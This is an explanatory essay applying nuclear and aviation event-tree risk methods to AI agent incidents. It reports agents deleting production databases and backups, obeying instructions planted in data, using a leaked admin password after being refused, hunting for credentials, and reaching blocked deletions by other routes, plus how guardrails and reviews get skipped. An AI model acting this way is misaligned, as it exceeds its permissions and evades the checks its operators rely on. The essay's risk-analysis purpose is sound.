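# Event-tree risk assessment for AI agent incidents: the method from nuclear and aviation safety

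## How nuclear and aviation analysts calculate accident frequency

Event-tree risk assessment is a way to estimate how often a given kind of accident will happen in a system with several safeguards against it. The analyst picks an event that could lead to an accident, estimates how often it occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard in turn fails to stop it. Engineers developed the method for nuclear power plants in the early 1970s, drawing on earlier work in defence and space. It is part of a wider practice called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list the paths to each kind of accident and estimate how often each path occurs. Aircraft makers do a related calculation when they seek approval for a new design.

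An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for people by acting on other systems. It can run commands, edit files, send messages and buy things. A single task may involve hundreds of these actions, with nobody approving each one. An agent incident is an event in which one of these actions causes harm, such as deleting a customer database that has no backup or emailing private records to the wrong address. A company that runs thousands of agent tasks a day would want to know how many serious incidents to expect in a year.

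Counting past incidents is a poor way to estimate how often the worst kinds happen if none has happened yet. Reactor engineers had the same problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which introduced event trees to US reactor safety, covered reactors that had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. (One reactor running for one year makes one reactor-year.) That record was reassuring but weak evidence. Even at an alarming rate of one melt per 100 reactor-years, there would have been about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none. The engineers needed a way to reason about accidents that nobody had yet observed.

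### Three questions

Two American risk analysts gave the field its standard definition of what such reasoning should produce. A risk analysis, according to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer to the opening question is a scenario. Write s for the scenario, p for its probability and x for the damage, and the three together make one row of a table. The risk R is the whole table:

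R = { (s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N) }

Kaplan and Garrick thought the simpler, common definition of risk as probability times consequence was misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Suppose a company expects ten agent incidents a year at $1,000 each, and one incident a century at $1 million. Both average $10,000 a year, but the company can easily absorb the small ones and might not survive the large one. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to sort the rows by damage and keep a running total of the probabilities, starting from the worst row. The result is a curve showing, for every level of damage, the probability of damage at least that bad. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly argues that the average loss is not enough for decision-makers who care more about the extremes than about the average.

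Each row is a class of scenarios. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes in many places, and the analyst has to choose the classes so that no event falls into two of them. Kaplan and Garrick also proposed a final row called "other" for every scenario the analyst has failed to think of. This row makes the table formally complete, and it requires the analyst to estimate the probability of the unimagined scenarios. The fact that none of them has happened so far is some evidence about how probable they are.

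In their paper, Kaplan and Garrick also reserve the word "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and use "probability" for a person's state of knowledge. For example, an engineer can say that a plant loses its grid connection with a frequency of about 0.03 a year, and express her confidence in that figure as an 80% probability that the true frequency lies between 0.01 and 0.1. In a later restatement, Kaplan called the middle item in each row its "likelihood", which can mean either frequency or probability.

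### The event tree and its formula

Analysts use an event tree to find the scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's table and calculate their likelihoods. An event tree is a diagram that starts from one initiating event, a departure from normal operation such as a burst pipe. It branches at each barrier, which is anything that can stop the initiating event from becoming harm, according to whether the barrier works or fails. Each path through the tree is one scenario and leads to an end state, such as "no damage" or "fuel melts".

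The frequency of a path is a product:

**path frequency = initiating-event frequency × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails, given that barrier 1 failed) × …**

and so on to the last barrier on the path, with every probability taken given the initiating event and everything that came before. Where a barrier works on the path in question, its chance of working takes the place of its chance of failing. The rule underneath is elementary. The probability that A and B both happen equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, and Paté-Cornell calls this rule essential to all computations of the chances of scenarios.

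Analysts find it hard to apply the word "given" in the formula, which means they must assume that the earlier failures have already happened. *Event Trees*, a manual from the Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that manages many of the country's western dams, warns about this difficulty. When engineers estimate the chance that erosion inside a dam will continue, they have to assume that the dam already has a flaw and that the erosion has already begun, however unlikely they think either is. A barrier's record under ordinary conditions may be a poor guide to how well it works after everything before it has gone wrong.

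The initiating-event frequency is a rate, measured in events per year, and has no upper limit. A plant might shut down unexpectedly six times in a year, and an agent might come across six thousand chances to do damage. Each of the other terms is the probability that a barrier works or fails on a single occasion, so it lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the rate by these probabilities gives accidents per year. If an analyst includes a second rate by mistake, the result is in accidents per year per year, so the units show the mistake. Dam engineers can start the tree with a yearly probability, as the Bureau of Reclamation's manual has them do, because two enormous floods in one year are rare enough to ignore. That shortcut would not work for agents, because the initiating event can happen many times in a year.

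If accidents arrive independently at a steady rate of F per year, the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−Ft). When Ft is small, this is almost equal to Ft. When Ft is larger, the probability is noticeably lower than Ft. At half an accident a year, the probability of at least one in a given year is 39%, and at three accidents a year it is 95%.

The branches at each fork must cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to one. The Bureau of Reclamation recommends summing them to verify the arithmetic. It also cautions against trees in which the estimated risk depends on how many branches the analyst draws. For example, an analyst who splits a single check into three steps and gives each a 0.1 chance of failing lowers the estimated chance that the check fails from 0.1 to 0.001, despite having learned nothing new about it.

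### A reactor loses its grid power

A small example with illustrative numbers shows the arithmetic. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, because radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying, and the pumps that remove this heat need electricity. Suppose the plant loses its connection to the grid 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. Backup diesel generators should then start, but they fail to supply power with probability 0.002. If they fail, the operators have some hours to restore power from any source before the water boils away, and they miss that deadline one time in ten.

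| Path after the plant loses grid power | Calculation | Frequency per year | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators work | 0.03 × 0.998 | 0.02994 | No damage |
| Generators fail, operators restore power in time | 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.9 | 0.000054 | No damage |
| Generators fail, operators do not restore power in time | 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.1 | 0.000006 | Core damage |

The three frequencies add up to 0.03, the yearly frequency of losing grid power, because every loss follows one of the three paths. The path to core damage has a frequency of 6 in a million per year.

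The 0.1 has to be the probability of missing the deadline when the grid is down and the generators have also failed. A hurricane that took down the power lines and flooded the generator building might also keep repair crews from reaching the site, so a utility's average repair time for ordinary outages would be much too short an estimate. Shared causes like this can account for most of the calculated accident frequency.

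Core damage has other causes, and analysts draw a separate event tree for each initiating event. If a small pipe breaks 0.001 times a year and emergency cooling then fails with probability 0.004, multiplying the two gives that path a frequency of 4 in a million per year. The analyst then adds the frequencies of all paths that end in the same state. Adding this path to the earlier one, at 6 in a million, gives 10 in a million per year, or one core damage accident in 100,000 reactor-years. Adding works as long as the analyst has not counted the same accident twice.

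### Where the generator figure comes from

Pairs of backup generators fail too rarely for analysts to estimate a failure probability such as 0.002 directly from operating records. Analysts instead calculate it from the probabilities of smaller failures, using a fault tree, a diagram that traces one failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that can cause it. Unlike an event tree, which runs forward in time to many outcomes, a fault tree has a single outcome at the top and its possible causes below.

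Suppose a plant has two generators, either of which can run the pumps. The failure at the top of the tree is "no power from either generator when the plant needs it". Again using invented numbers, a generator might fail to start (0.02), stop while running (0.01), or be disconnected because a maintenance crew forgot to reconnect it (0.01). Any one of these disables the generator, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate and adds the probabilities to get 0.04. Subtracting the overlap, where more than one happens together, would give 0.0395, but analysts rarely make this correction when the probabilities are this small. The top failure requires losing both generators, so the analyst joins the two with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, which gives 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

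Both generators, however, draw on one fuel tank. If the probability that bad fuel stops both is 0.0004, analysts add it to the fault tree as a separate cause of losing all backup power, which brings the total probability to 0.002, the figure in the table above. The tree then has ten minimal combinations of faults that cause this loss: nine pairs, each with one fault from each generator, and bad fuel by itself. Bad fuel accounts for a fifth of the total, and improving the generators' starters would not reduce the risk from it.

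The method is attractive because it needs data only on parts. Pumps, valves and switches fail often enough, in enough plants, for people to keep records of the failures, and the same is true of errors by the people who operate and maintain them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that an analyst can use those records to estimate how likely a whole system is to fail, even if there are no data on that system failing. Paté-Cornell adds that when the first nuclear plants were new, the best experience with similar parts came from the reactors in US Navy submarines.

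### What the reactor studies found

Earlier attempts to quantify the risk of reactor accidents had gone badly. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that an accident in which emergency cooling and containment both failed could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The laboratory had little evidence of how likely such an accident was. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and settled on roughly one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

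An unpublished update some years later did no better. One of its estimates implied that a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. Another, which combined judgement, failure data and system diagrams, ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. At the lower end, a reactor would have one accident in several hundred thousand times the age of the universe. The commission's regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless. Multiplying many small probabilities as if the failures were independent tends to produce estimates this low, and the Reactor Safety Study conceded that reliability techniques had generally led to estimates so small that they contradicted common experience.

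The commission tried again in the summer of 1972, appointing Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the study. Saul Levine, of the commission's staff, ran the work from day to day. According to the study, 60 people put in 70 person-years over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. In a later history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the cost at $3 million and says that the team took fault-tree methods far beyond earlier efforts, but that limited data made the calculations uncertain. The final report came out in October 1975 as WASH-1400, the name most people in the field still use.

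The team's simplified tree for a large pipe break branches on whether each of four things works: electric power, then emergency core cooling, then the systems that remove radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and finally the containment, the thick leaktight building around the reactor. Four yes-or-no branches make sixteen paths, but the team cut these to seven by removing branches that were impossible or made no difference. Without electricity, the cooling pumps can't run, so the tree needs no branch on which they do. If core cooling fails, the core melts and the containment eventually fails in any case, so the tree doesn't branch on containment there. Each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the path, so once the power has gone, the probability that cooling fails is 1. The team also treated the probability that any barrier works as 1, reasoning that failure probabilities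 were generally below 0.1 and the error would be small.

For the pressurized water reactor, the more common of the two designs in the study, the full trees contained roughly 1,000 sequences that ended in a melted core. Many of these involved much the same physics, so the team grouped the sequences into 38 cases, calculated the release of radioactivity for each, and sorted the results into nine release categories. They then multiplied the probability of each release by the probability of the weather that would carry it and the probability of the number of people downwind. Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if they are independent, which the team had to argue for. Violent weather might conceivably cause an accident, but it would also disperse the radioactivity quickly, so they expected the two effects to roughly cancel.

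The team added the frequencies of all the paths and estimated one core melt about every 20,000 reactor-years. They expected 100 plants to be running by about 1980. At the estimated rate, those plants together would have a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year and about a 14% chance of at least one over 30 years.

The team estimated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. It put the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at about one in 3 million per plant per year, and the chance of one with a thousand or more at one in 100 million. Dividing the first figure by the melt frequency implies that only about one melt in 150 would kill ten or more people soon after the accident. The difference comes from the branches after the melt, where the containment usually holds for some time, the wind usually blows towards sparsely populated areas, and people evacuate. How frightening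 a PRA result sounds therefore depends a good deal on which end state the analyst reports.

The study gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, which outside reviewers soon judged far too narrow. It covered equipment failures and human mistakes but left sabotage and other deliberate acts out of its initiating events, so its figures apply only to plants where nobody is trying to cause harm.

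NUREG-1150, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in December 1990, repeated the WASH-1400 analysis with methods refined over another fifteen years. WASH-1400 had examined two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and treated them as representative of the whole fleet. NUREG-1150 assessed five plants separately, including those two. It compared its results with safety goals that the commission had set in the meantime. One goal limited the average risk that an accident would kill a given person nearby soon afterwards to 5 in 10 million per reactor-year. The estimate for a typical pressurized water reactor was 2 in 100 million, 25 times below the goal, and the estimate for a typical boiling water reactor was 10,000 times below it. Rasmussen later observed that the two studies' estimates of how often a core would melt agreed closely and that their ranges of uncertainty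 overlapped. This agreement is some evidence that the method is consistent, but it can't show that either estimate is right, since both rest on the same kind of reasoning.

Core damage frequency has since replaced core melt frequency and become the standard summary figure for a reactor. It is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel in the core, though definitions differ between countries and some people use the two terms interchangeably. Published estimates are typically a few per 100,000 reactor-years. EDF Energy, the British nuclear operator, describes an assessment of this kind in which software joins the fault trees to the event trees and tracks the dependencies between steps. The analysis covers the reactor at full power and during refuelling, for as long as any fuel remains in the vessel, since accidents can happen while a plant is shut down.

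Core damage frequency measures how well the plant protects its fuel. Analysts deliberately leave harm to the public to later stages of the analysis, which account for the containment, the weather and the people living nearby.

### Aviation and the one-in-a-billion target

Aircraft manufacturers use many of the same tools for a different purpose, which is to show that a new airliner's systems are safe enough for approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a non-binding advisory circular numbered AC 25.1309-1B, describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulation. The manufacturer lists the aircraft's "failure conditions," such as the loss of all flight displays, and classifies each by its worst effects. The class determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

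| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
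| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

When people talk of aviation-grade safety, they usually mean the figure of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. In words, the regulator's standard is that the condition should not occur during the operating life of all airplanes of the type. To show that a design meets this standard, engineers typically reason backwards from the condition to its causes, as in a fault tree. An early version of the guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), calls this the deductive or "how could it happen" approach.

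The Federal Aviation Administration does not accept a good calculation alone. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer says it is, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or that matter only in extremely rare conditions. The agency also says that numerical analysis alone is generally insufficient for failures classed as catastrophic, because the method is too variable and uncertain. For escape slides and emergency lighting, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of numerical analysis, because it found that evacuations differ in too many ways to define suitable scenarios. If a system is too complex to test in every state, the manufacturer may rely on a disciplined development process to limit design errors. People who work on software agents also face scenarios that are hard to define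 and systems that can't be fully tested.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the one-in-a-billion figure was derived. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, a round number that did not come from a count. Dividing the limit equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

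A certification target sets the maximum frequency for one failure condition, and a design either meets it or fails. It is not an estimate of total risk. The condition's actual frequency could be far below the limit, or above it if the analysis was wrong. Suppose all the airplanes of one type fly a combined 100 million hours over their service lives. A condition exactly at the limit of one per billion flight hours would occur 0.1 times on average, so it will probably never happen. A hundred such conditions would produce ten accidents on average, even though each condition met its target.

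The total also includes accidents that no failure condition covers, such as a crew flying a sound airplane into a hillside in fog. The rule behind the circular also leaves out some mechanical dangers, such as fragments from a broken engine rotor, because other rules deal with them. To estimate how often airliners crash for any reason, analysts build causal models that look much more like the reactor trees. Such a model starts from an event like an engine failure during take-off, follows what the crew and the aircraft do next, and ends in a safe stop, a safe flight or a crash.

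The company using the agents wants to know the total frequency of incidents. If a supplier promises that its agent will make a particular error less than once in a million actions, that is a certification-style target. At ten million actions a month, it allows nearly ten such errors a month. It doesn't cover other errors the agent might make, or how many errors the company's own barriers would catch.

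## Drawing the event tree for an AI agent

Analysts can draw the event tree for an agent much as they would for a reactor, but they have to define things that reactor engineers can take for granted. Everyone at a nuclear plant knows when it loses its grid connection, whereas an agent's chance to do damage usually looks like a routine part of its task.

A company's developers use a coding agent to write programs, run tests and fix bugs. Some of the agent's sessions run on machines that can reach the live production database, which holds customer records. The company wants to know how often the agent will delete those records. To draw the tree, the analyst specifies the end state, chooses a unit of exposure, defines the opportunity, adds a branch for whether the agent attempts the deletion, and then places the barriers in the order they act.

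### The end state

"The agent deletes the database" is too vague to be an end state, because it leaves open whether the company gets the data back. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three incidents that all fit this end state, though none caused a permanent loss. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted an application's production database during a freeze on changes, and the platform's rollback feature restored it. In February 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club along with its automated snapshots, and the data was restored a day later from a snapshot that the cloud provider held internally. In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume that held both the production database and its backups, and the provider recovered the data from its own backups.

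The end state also needs a deadline. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes what appears to be the PocketOS case and reports that nobody could recover the backups. Both accounts could be accurate if they date from different days. A company might therefore count records as lost for good if it has not restored them within a week.

The analyst also has to decide which data matter. Kaya and colleagues ran agents on nine database systems holding an invented shop's records. With the systems' default permissions, 392 trials ended in the permanent loss of protected records. In 215 of those, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Whether that is an accident depends on whether anyone was relying on the copy.

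Existing definitions help to separate harm from near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the OECD uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to harm, and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, similarly marks harm as realised only when a real party experienced the consequence. In the running example, the worst end state is "original customer records lost for good". A second end state, "outage", covers records that the company deletes and then restores.

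### The unit of exposure

Reactor analysts count reactor-years, while an analyst of agents can count sessions, tasks or tool calls (single actions, such as running one command). Tool calls are easy to count from logs, but one deletion may take several, and the calls within a session are closely related. Tasks match how people think about the work, but it is often unclear where one ends and the next begins. The example uses sessions because they have a clear start and finish, and an agent often keeps the same credentials throughout. It includes a separate term for the number of opportunities per session.

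Every other figure must then match the chosen unit. If an agent attempts a deletion in 1% of the sessions that offer an opportunity, multiplying that 1% by the number of tool calls would greatly inflate the answer. This mistake is easy to make with published test results because their units vary. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) found seventeen different units across 102 evaluations.

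### The opportunity

In the example, an opportunity arises when a session can send commands to the production database and the task gives the agent a reason to delete or overwrite data. An analyst could drop the second condition and count every connected session, which would give many more opportunities and a much lower propensity. Either definition works in principle, provided the analyst uses the same one to count opportunities and measure propensity.

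The definition of the initiating event should not require that the agent's account has permission to delete anything, because permissions get their own branch later in the tree. An analyst who counts only sessions with deletion rights and then multiplies by the chance that permissions fail gives the company credit twice for the same protection.

Results from Kaya and colleagues show why opportunity should be counted separately from propensity. In one task, the agent had to summarise recent support notes, one of which contained a planted instruction to delete all cancelled orders. On PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the agent read the note in 51 of 72 trials and obeyed it in 43% of those. On Cassandra, it read the note in only 9 of 72 trials and obeyed once. On Kafka, a system for streams of messages, it never read the note. The models had trouble retrieving data from some of these systems,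 so they seldom saw the instruction there. The zero on Kafka is therefore not evidence that the agents would ignore a planted instruction if they read it.

The researchers also left an administrator's password in the data. They designed one task to test whether an agent would use it after the database refused a request. No agent did in 288 trials, but none of them had seen the password. Across all the trials with restricted permissions, agents saw the password in 106 and used it in 24 of those, so the propensity given an opportunity was about 23%. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, so this percentage may not apply to the agents that companies buy.

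The analyst needs to define the harmful action as carefully as the opportunity. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe three developers who ran coding agents with approval prompts switched off and with credentials that reached production systems. Two of the agents deleted tables in production. Each was a temporary table that the developer had just created and meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing. If the analyst defines the harmful action as "deleting a production table", these deletions count as attempts, but they shouldn't, because they were part of the work. A better definition is "deleting production records that the company wants to keep". Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security firm, point out that nothing in the set-up would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one.

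### The attempt, the barriers and the formula

The tree's first branch asks whether the agent attempts the deletion. An attempt is the issuing of the command, whether or not anything stops it, and the probability of an attempt given an opportunity is the agent's propensity. After the attempt come four barriers:

- **Permissions** determine which commands the agent's account may run.
- **The guardrail** is an automatic check that allows or blocks each action before it runs.
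- **Human review** is a person's decision to approve or refuse the action.
- **Recovery** is the restoration of the records from a backup after the deletion.

Multiplying along the worst path gives the formula for the whole tree:

**expected harm per year = sessions per year × opportunities per session × propensity × P(permissions fail) × P(guardrail fails) × P(review fails) × P(recovery fails)**

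The result is the expected number of times per year that the company permanently loses records. Multiplying it by the average cost of such a loss gives the expected yearly cost. As in the reactor tree, each probability assumes that everything before it on the path has already happened.

Writing N for opportunities per year, p for propensity, and q₁ to q₄ for the probabilities that permissions, guardrail, review and recovery fail, the tree has six paths:

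| Path | Frequency per year | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not attempt the deletion | N(1 − p) | No harm |
| Agent attempts it, permissions stop it | Np(1 − q₁) | No harm |
| Permissions fail, guardrail stops it | Npq₁(1 − q₂) | No harm |
| Guardrail also fails, reviewer refuses | Npq₁q₂(1 − q₃) | No harm |
| Reviewer approves, company restores the records | Npq₁q₂q₃(1 − q₄) | Outage |
| Reviewer approves, company cannot restore them | Npq₁q₂q₃q₄ | Records lost for good |

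The six frequencies add up to N.

Permissions come first in the tree because the company sets them before the session starts, although the database may not check them until the command arrives, after the guardrail and the reviewer have checked it. Multiplying the branch probabilities gives the same result in either order, but the individual probabilities differ. With permissions first, the analyst needs to know how often the guardrail misses commands that the account is allowed to run. If the guardrail is best at catching commands that the permissions would have blocked anyway, its overall catch rate will overstate its usefulness.

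Unlike the other barriers, recovery happens after the damage, and it may have a time limit. The database Cassandra by default takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, agents with default permissions destroyed protected records on Cassandra in 62 of 432 trials, and the researchers recovered all the records. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, and recovery reduced the number of trials with losses from 68 to 17. The researchers began recovery seconds after the mistake. A company that noticed a dropped ClickHouse table the next morning would be too late, so P(recovery fails) depends partly on how quickly somebody notices.

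### Why attempts and harm need separate counts

The first part of the formula, sessions × opportunities per session × propensity, gives attempts per year. This is how many attempts the barriers have to stop, but it doesn't measure harm. A company with a thousand attempts a year and excellent barriers could be safer than one with ten attempts and no backups.

Some published counts of attempts include harmless actions. Kaya and colleagues recorded an attempt whenever an agent issued a command that deletes or changes data, so they recorded attempts in 90% of trials of a control task that asked for a deletion. They warn about this, and an analyst would have to remove the requested deletions before using such a figure as a propensity.

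It is a more serious error to measure propensity with the barriers switched on. Bouke cites a study in which agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. The propensity is 82%, and the barriers let half of those runs through (0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41). If an analyst takes 41% as the propensity and then multiplies by the barriers' failure rate, the estimate falls to about 20%, half the true 41%, because the analyst has counted the barriers twice.

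This error always makes the system look safer, and it grows as the barriers improve. In another evaluation that Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. The success rate was therefore 12% of all runs, and the barriers failed in 13% of the runs with an attempt. Multiplying these two figures gives 1.6%, which is nearly eight times too low.

Analysts can avoid the error by counting attempts before any barrier acts, which requires logs that include blocked attempts. If they only have the rate of successful harmful actions, they can use it in place of propensity and omit from the formula every barrier that was active in the test. They can also test the agent on a copy of the database where every command succeeds, although the agent may behave differently when nothing is refused.

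### Where the tree should start

The formula starts from opportunities, but an analyst could instead start from attempts. An attempt to delete customer records is a clearer departure from normal operation than an opportunity to do so, and in that way it resembles the events that start reactor trees. Attempts are also easier to count because they leave commands in a log, whereas someone has to read sessions and judge which ones contained an opportunity.

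Starting from opportunities is useful because the number of opportunities and the model's propensity can change separately. When the company installs a new model, the propensity may change while the number of opportunities stays roughly the same. Giving the agent to another fifty developers adds opportunities without changing the propensity much. A count of past attempts alone goes out of date whenever the model changes. It may also be too low, since logs often omit attempts that no guardrail examined.

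Test results fit more easily into a tree that starts from opportunities. Test designers usually plant a hazard in every task, so every task presents an opportunity. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses a benchmark of 328 such tasks and cautions that its results "do not establish a production incident rate". To get that rate, the analyst also needs to know how often a real session presents the same hazard.

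### A tree for each cause

An agent might delete the records for different reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a guardrail in the company's coding agent, gives examples from an internal incident log. In one case a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent failed to log in partway through a task and began searching for other credentials. The log also includes attempts to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic lists two other possible causes, instructions planted by an outsider and a model pursuing a goal of its own, though it said it was not seeing the second in practice.

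For the database example, this suggests one tree for misread instructions, one for blocked tasks and one for planted instructions. Vague requests lead to misreadings, broken logins and missing files lead to blocked tasks, and planted instructions depend on what outsiders can write into the material the agent reads. As with the reactor's trees, the analyst then adds the results, counting each deletion only once. The analyst would need a fourth tree for an agent that pursues its own goal, and the frequency of that event would be very hard to estimate.

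Barriers also perform differently against each cause. When Kaya and colleagues gave agents on PostgreSQL a more restricted account, the number of trials in which original records were permanently lost stayed at 21 of 432. Under the default account, 11 of the 21 losses came from the planted instruction, which asked for an ordinary deletion of rows that the restricted account also allowed. On Valkey, an in-memory database, nearly all the losses came from commands that wipe a whole database. The restricted account blocked those commands, and losses fell from 48 trials to none. The tree therefore can't use a single value of P(permissions fail) for both ordinary deletions and whole-database wipes.

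Averaging each barrier's miss rate over the causes before multiplying can badly distort the result. Suppose that half of all attempts come from misread instructions, which permissions and the guardrail each miss 10% of the time, and half come from planted instructions, which each misses 90% of the time. The share of attempts that pass both barriers is the average of 1% and 81%, or 41%. An analyst who averages first gets a miss rate of 50% for each barrier and multiplies them to get 25%.

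### Barriers that nobody consults

A guardrail can't stop an action it never checks. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project folder without a check by the classifier, the model that acts as the guardrail. The classifier does check shell commands and most other actions that could do serious damage. Skipping the check on project files saves time on routine work, and developers can undo edits to them. But the classifier's miss rate doesn't apply to those edits, even if one later leads to lost data.

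The analyst can add a branch just before each barrier that asks whether the action reaches it. If a share c of attempts reaches the guardrail, and m is the guardrail's miss rate on those, then:

**P(guardrail fails) = (1 − c) + c × m**

If 80% of attempts reach a guardrail and it misses 10% of those, the probability of failure is 28%, because 20% of attempts never reach the guardrail and it misses another 8%. A guardrail that never missed would only reduce this to 20%.

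The same branch can show that a barrier is in the wrong place. In auto mode, a person steps in mainly after the classifier has blocked several actions. If the classifier wrongly allows a deletion, the command runs and no reviewer sees it, so P(review fails) on that path is 1. An analyst who entered a typical reviewer's miss rate there would count protection that doesn't exist. This arrangement is now common because auto mode is the standard setting on several Claude Code plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The three developers Salomon and colleagues describe had switched off approvals altogether, so they had no review branch either.

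Incident reports often leave it unclear whether an action reached a guardrail. *The Agent Incident Registry* records these cases as "unknown", and analysts who estimate c from incident reports should do the same.

### Searching for paths forwards and backwards

A tree can only include the paths that somebody has thought of. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a structured way to search for more. They doubt that combining the failure rates of parts, as reactor engineers do, will work for AI, because nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, and because an AI system can fail in ways its designers never considered. In their framework, PRA for AI, assessors therefore place likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude.

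The framework begins with a list of a system's traits, sorted into capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances (the access and surroundings that let the system act). A fourth category, impact domains, covers the people and institutions that might be harmed. Assessors trace a path from a trait to a harm in six parts: the trait, the hazard it directly creates, the intermediate steps, the ways the risk spreads or grows between steps, the hazard just before the harm, and the area of life where the harm occurs.

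They search in both directions. Working forwards, they start from a trait and ask what could follow, often with an event tree. In the database example, the trait might be a credential that reaches production. The agent uses it during a clean-up, the deletion goes through, and the company's customers lose their records. Working backwards, they start from the harm and ask what must have happened first, as in a fault tree. For the company to lose its records for good, the live copy must disappear and every backup must fail. One event can cause both, as in the PocketOS case, where one deletion removed the database and the backups stored beside it. A forward tree that treats recovery as a separate last step could easily miss this.

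Wisakanto and colleagues add some prompts to widen the search. One is to take each trait in turn, imagine it at its maximum plausible level while the others stay fixed, and look for new harms. For example, an analyst might ask what the coding agent could delete with an administrator's credentials. Another is to look for harm from competence as well as from error. When Kaya and colleagues asked agents to free up disk space, some did so by deleting the backup copy of the orders table.

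The framework puts breadth ahead of precision and focuses mainly on harm to society at large, so much of it goes beyond what one company needs for one database. Its categories also overlap by design, so that assessors are less likely to miss something. An event tree can't have overlapping categories, so if the same accident turns up in both searches or under two traits, the analyst has to merge the duplicates before adding frequencies.

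### When a blocked agent tries again

The tree ends every blocked deletion at "no harm", but a real agent usually carries on with its task. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer approach, and Anthropic reports that it usually finds one or asks the user. The system stops the agent only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. It then calls a person, or ends the session if nobody is available.

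Sometimes an agent does the damage with the next approach it tries after being blocked. In the disk-space task, after the database refused a command, agents then deleted rows from the same table by a means that their account still allowed. Kaya and colleagues found this in 6 of 36 comparable trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. A one-pass tree would have recorded each refusal as a success for the permissions.

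Repeated attempts can make a barrier much less effective. If a guardrail misses 10% of harmful commands and an agent makes five attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, assuming the misses are independent. In practice they may not be, because the guardrail might block the same command every time, or the agent might switch to a kind of command that the guardrail handles badly.

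Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in modeling cyberattacks on industrial plants. In *Safety Graph*, they argue that earlier models stop at the response to a fault, although the response changes the state of the system and can make a new path possible. In their simulated chemical plant, a critical failure seemed unreachable until the model included these responses.

### A model with repeated tries

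Bouke's model replaces the single pass with a sequence of up to K tries (Bouke calls them "attempts"), most of which involve nothing harmful. The run can end at any try in one of three ways. The agent may complete the task within its approved limits. It may stop safely, by reporting that it can't do the task or by handing it to a person. Or it may "escape", meaning one of its actions has an effect outside the approved limits, such as deleting customer records. Otherwise the run continues, including when a harmful action is blocked.

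The probability that a run ends in a particular way at a given try, if it has lasted that long, is called a hazard. Bouke writes s for the hazard of completion, g for safe stopping and e for escape. The escape hazard is a product:

**e = a × b**

Here a is the probability that the agent attempts a harmful action on this try, and b is the probability that the boundary fails to stop the attempt. In the database example, a is the propensity per try, and b is P(permissions fail) × P(guardrail fails) × P(review fails).

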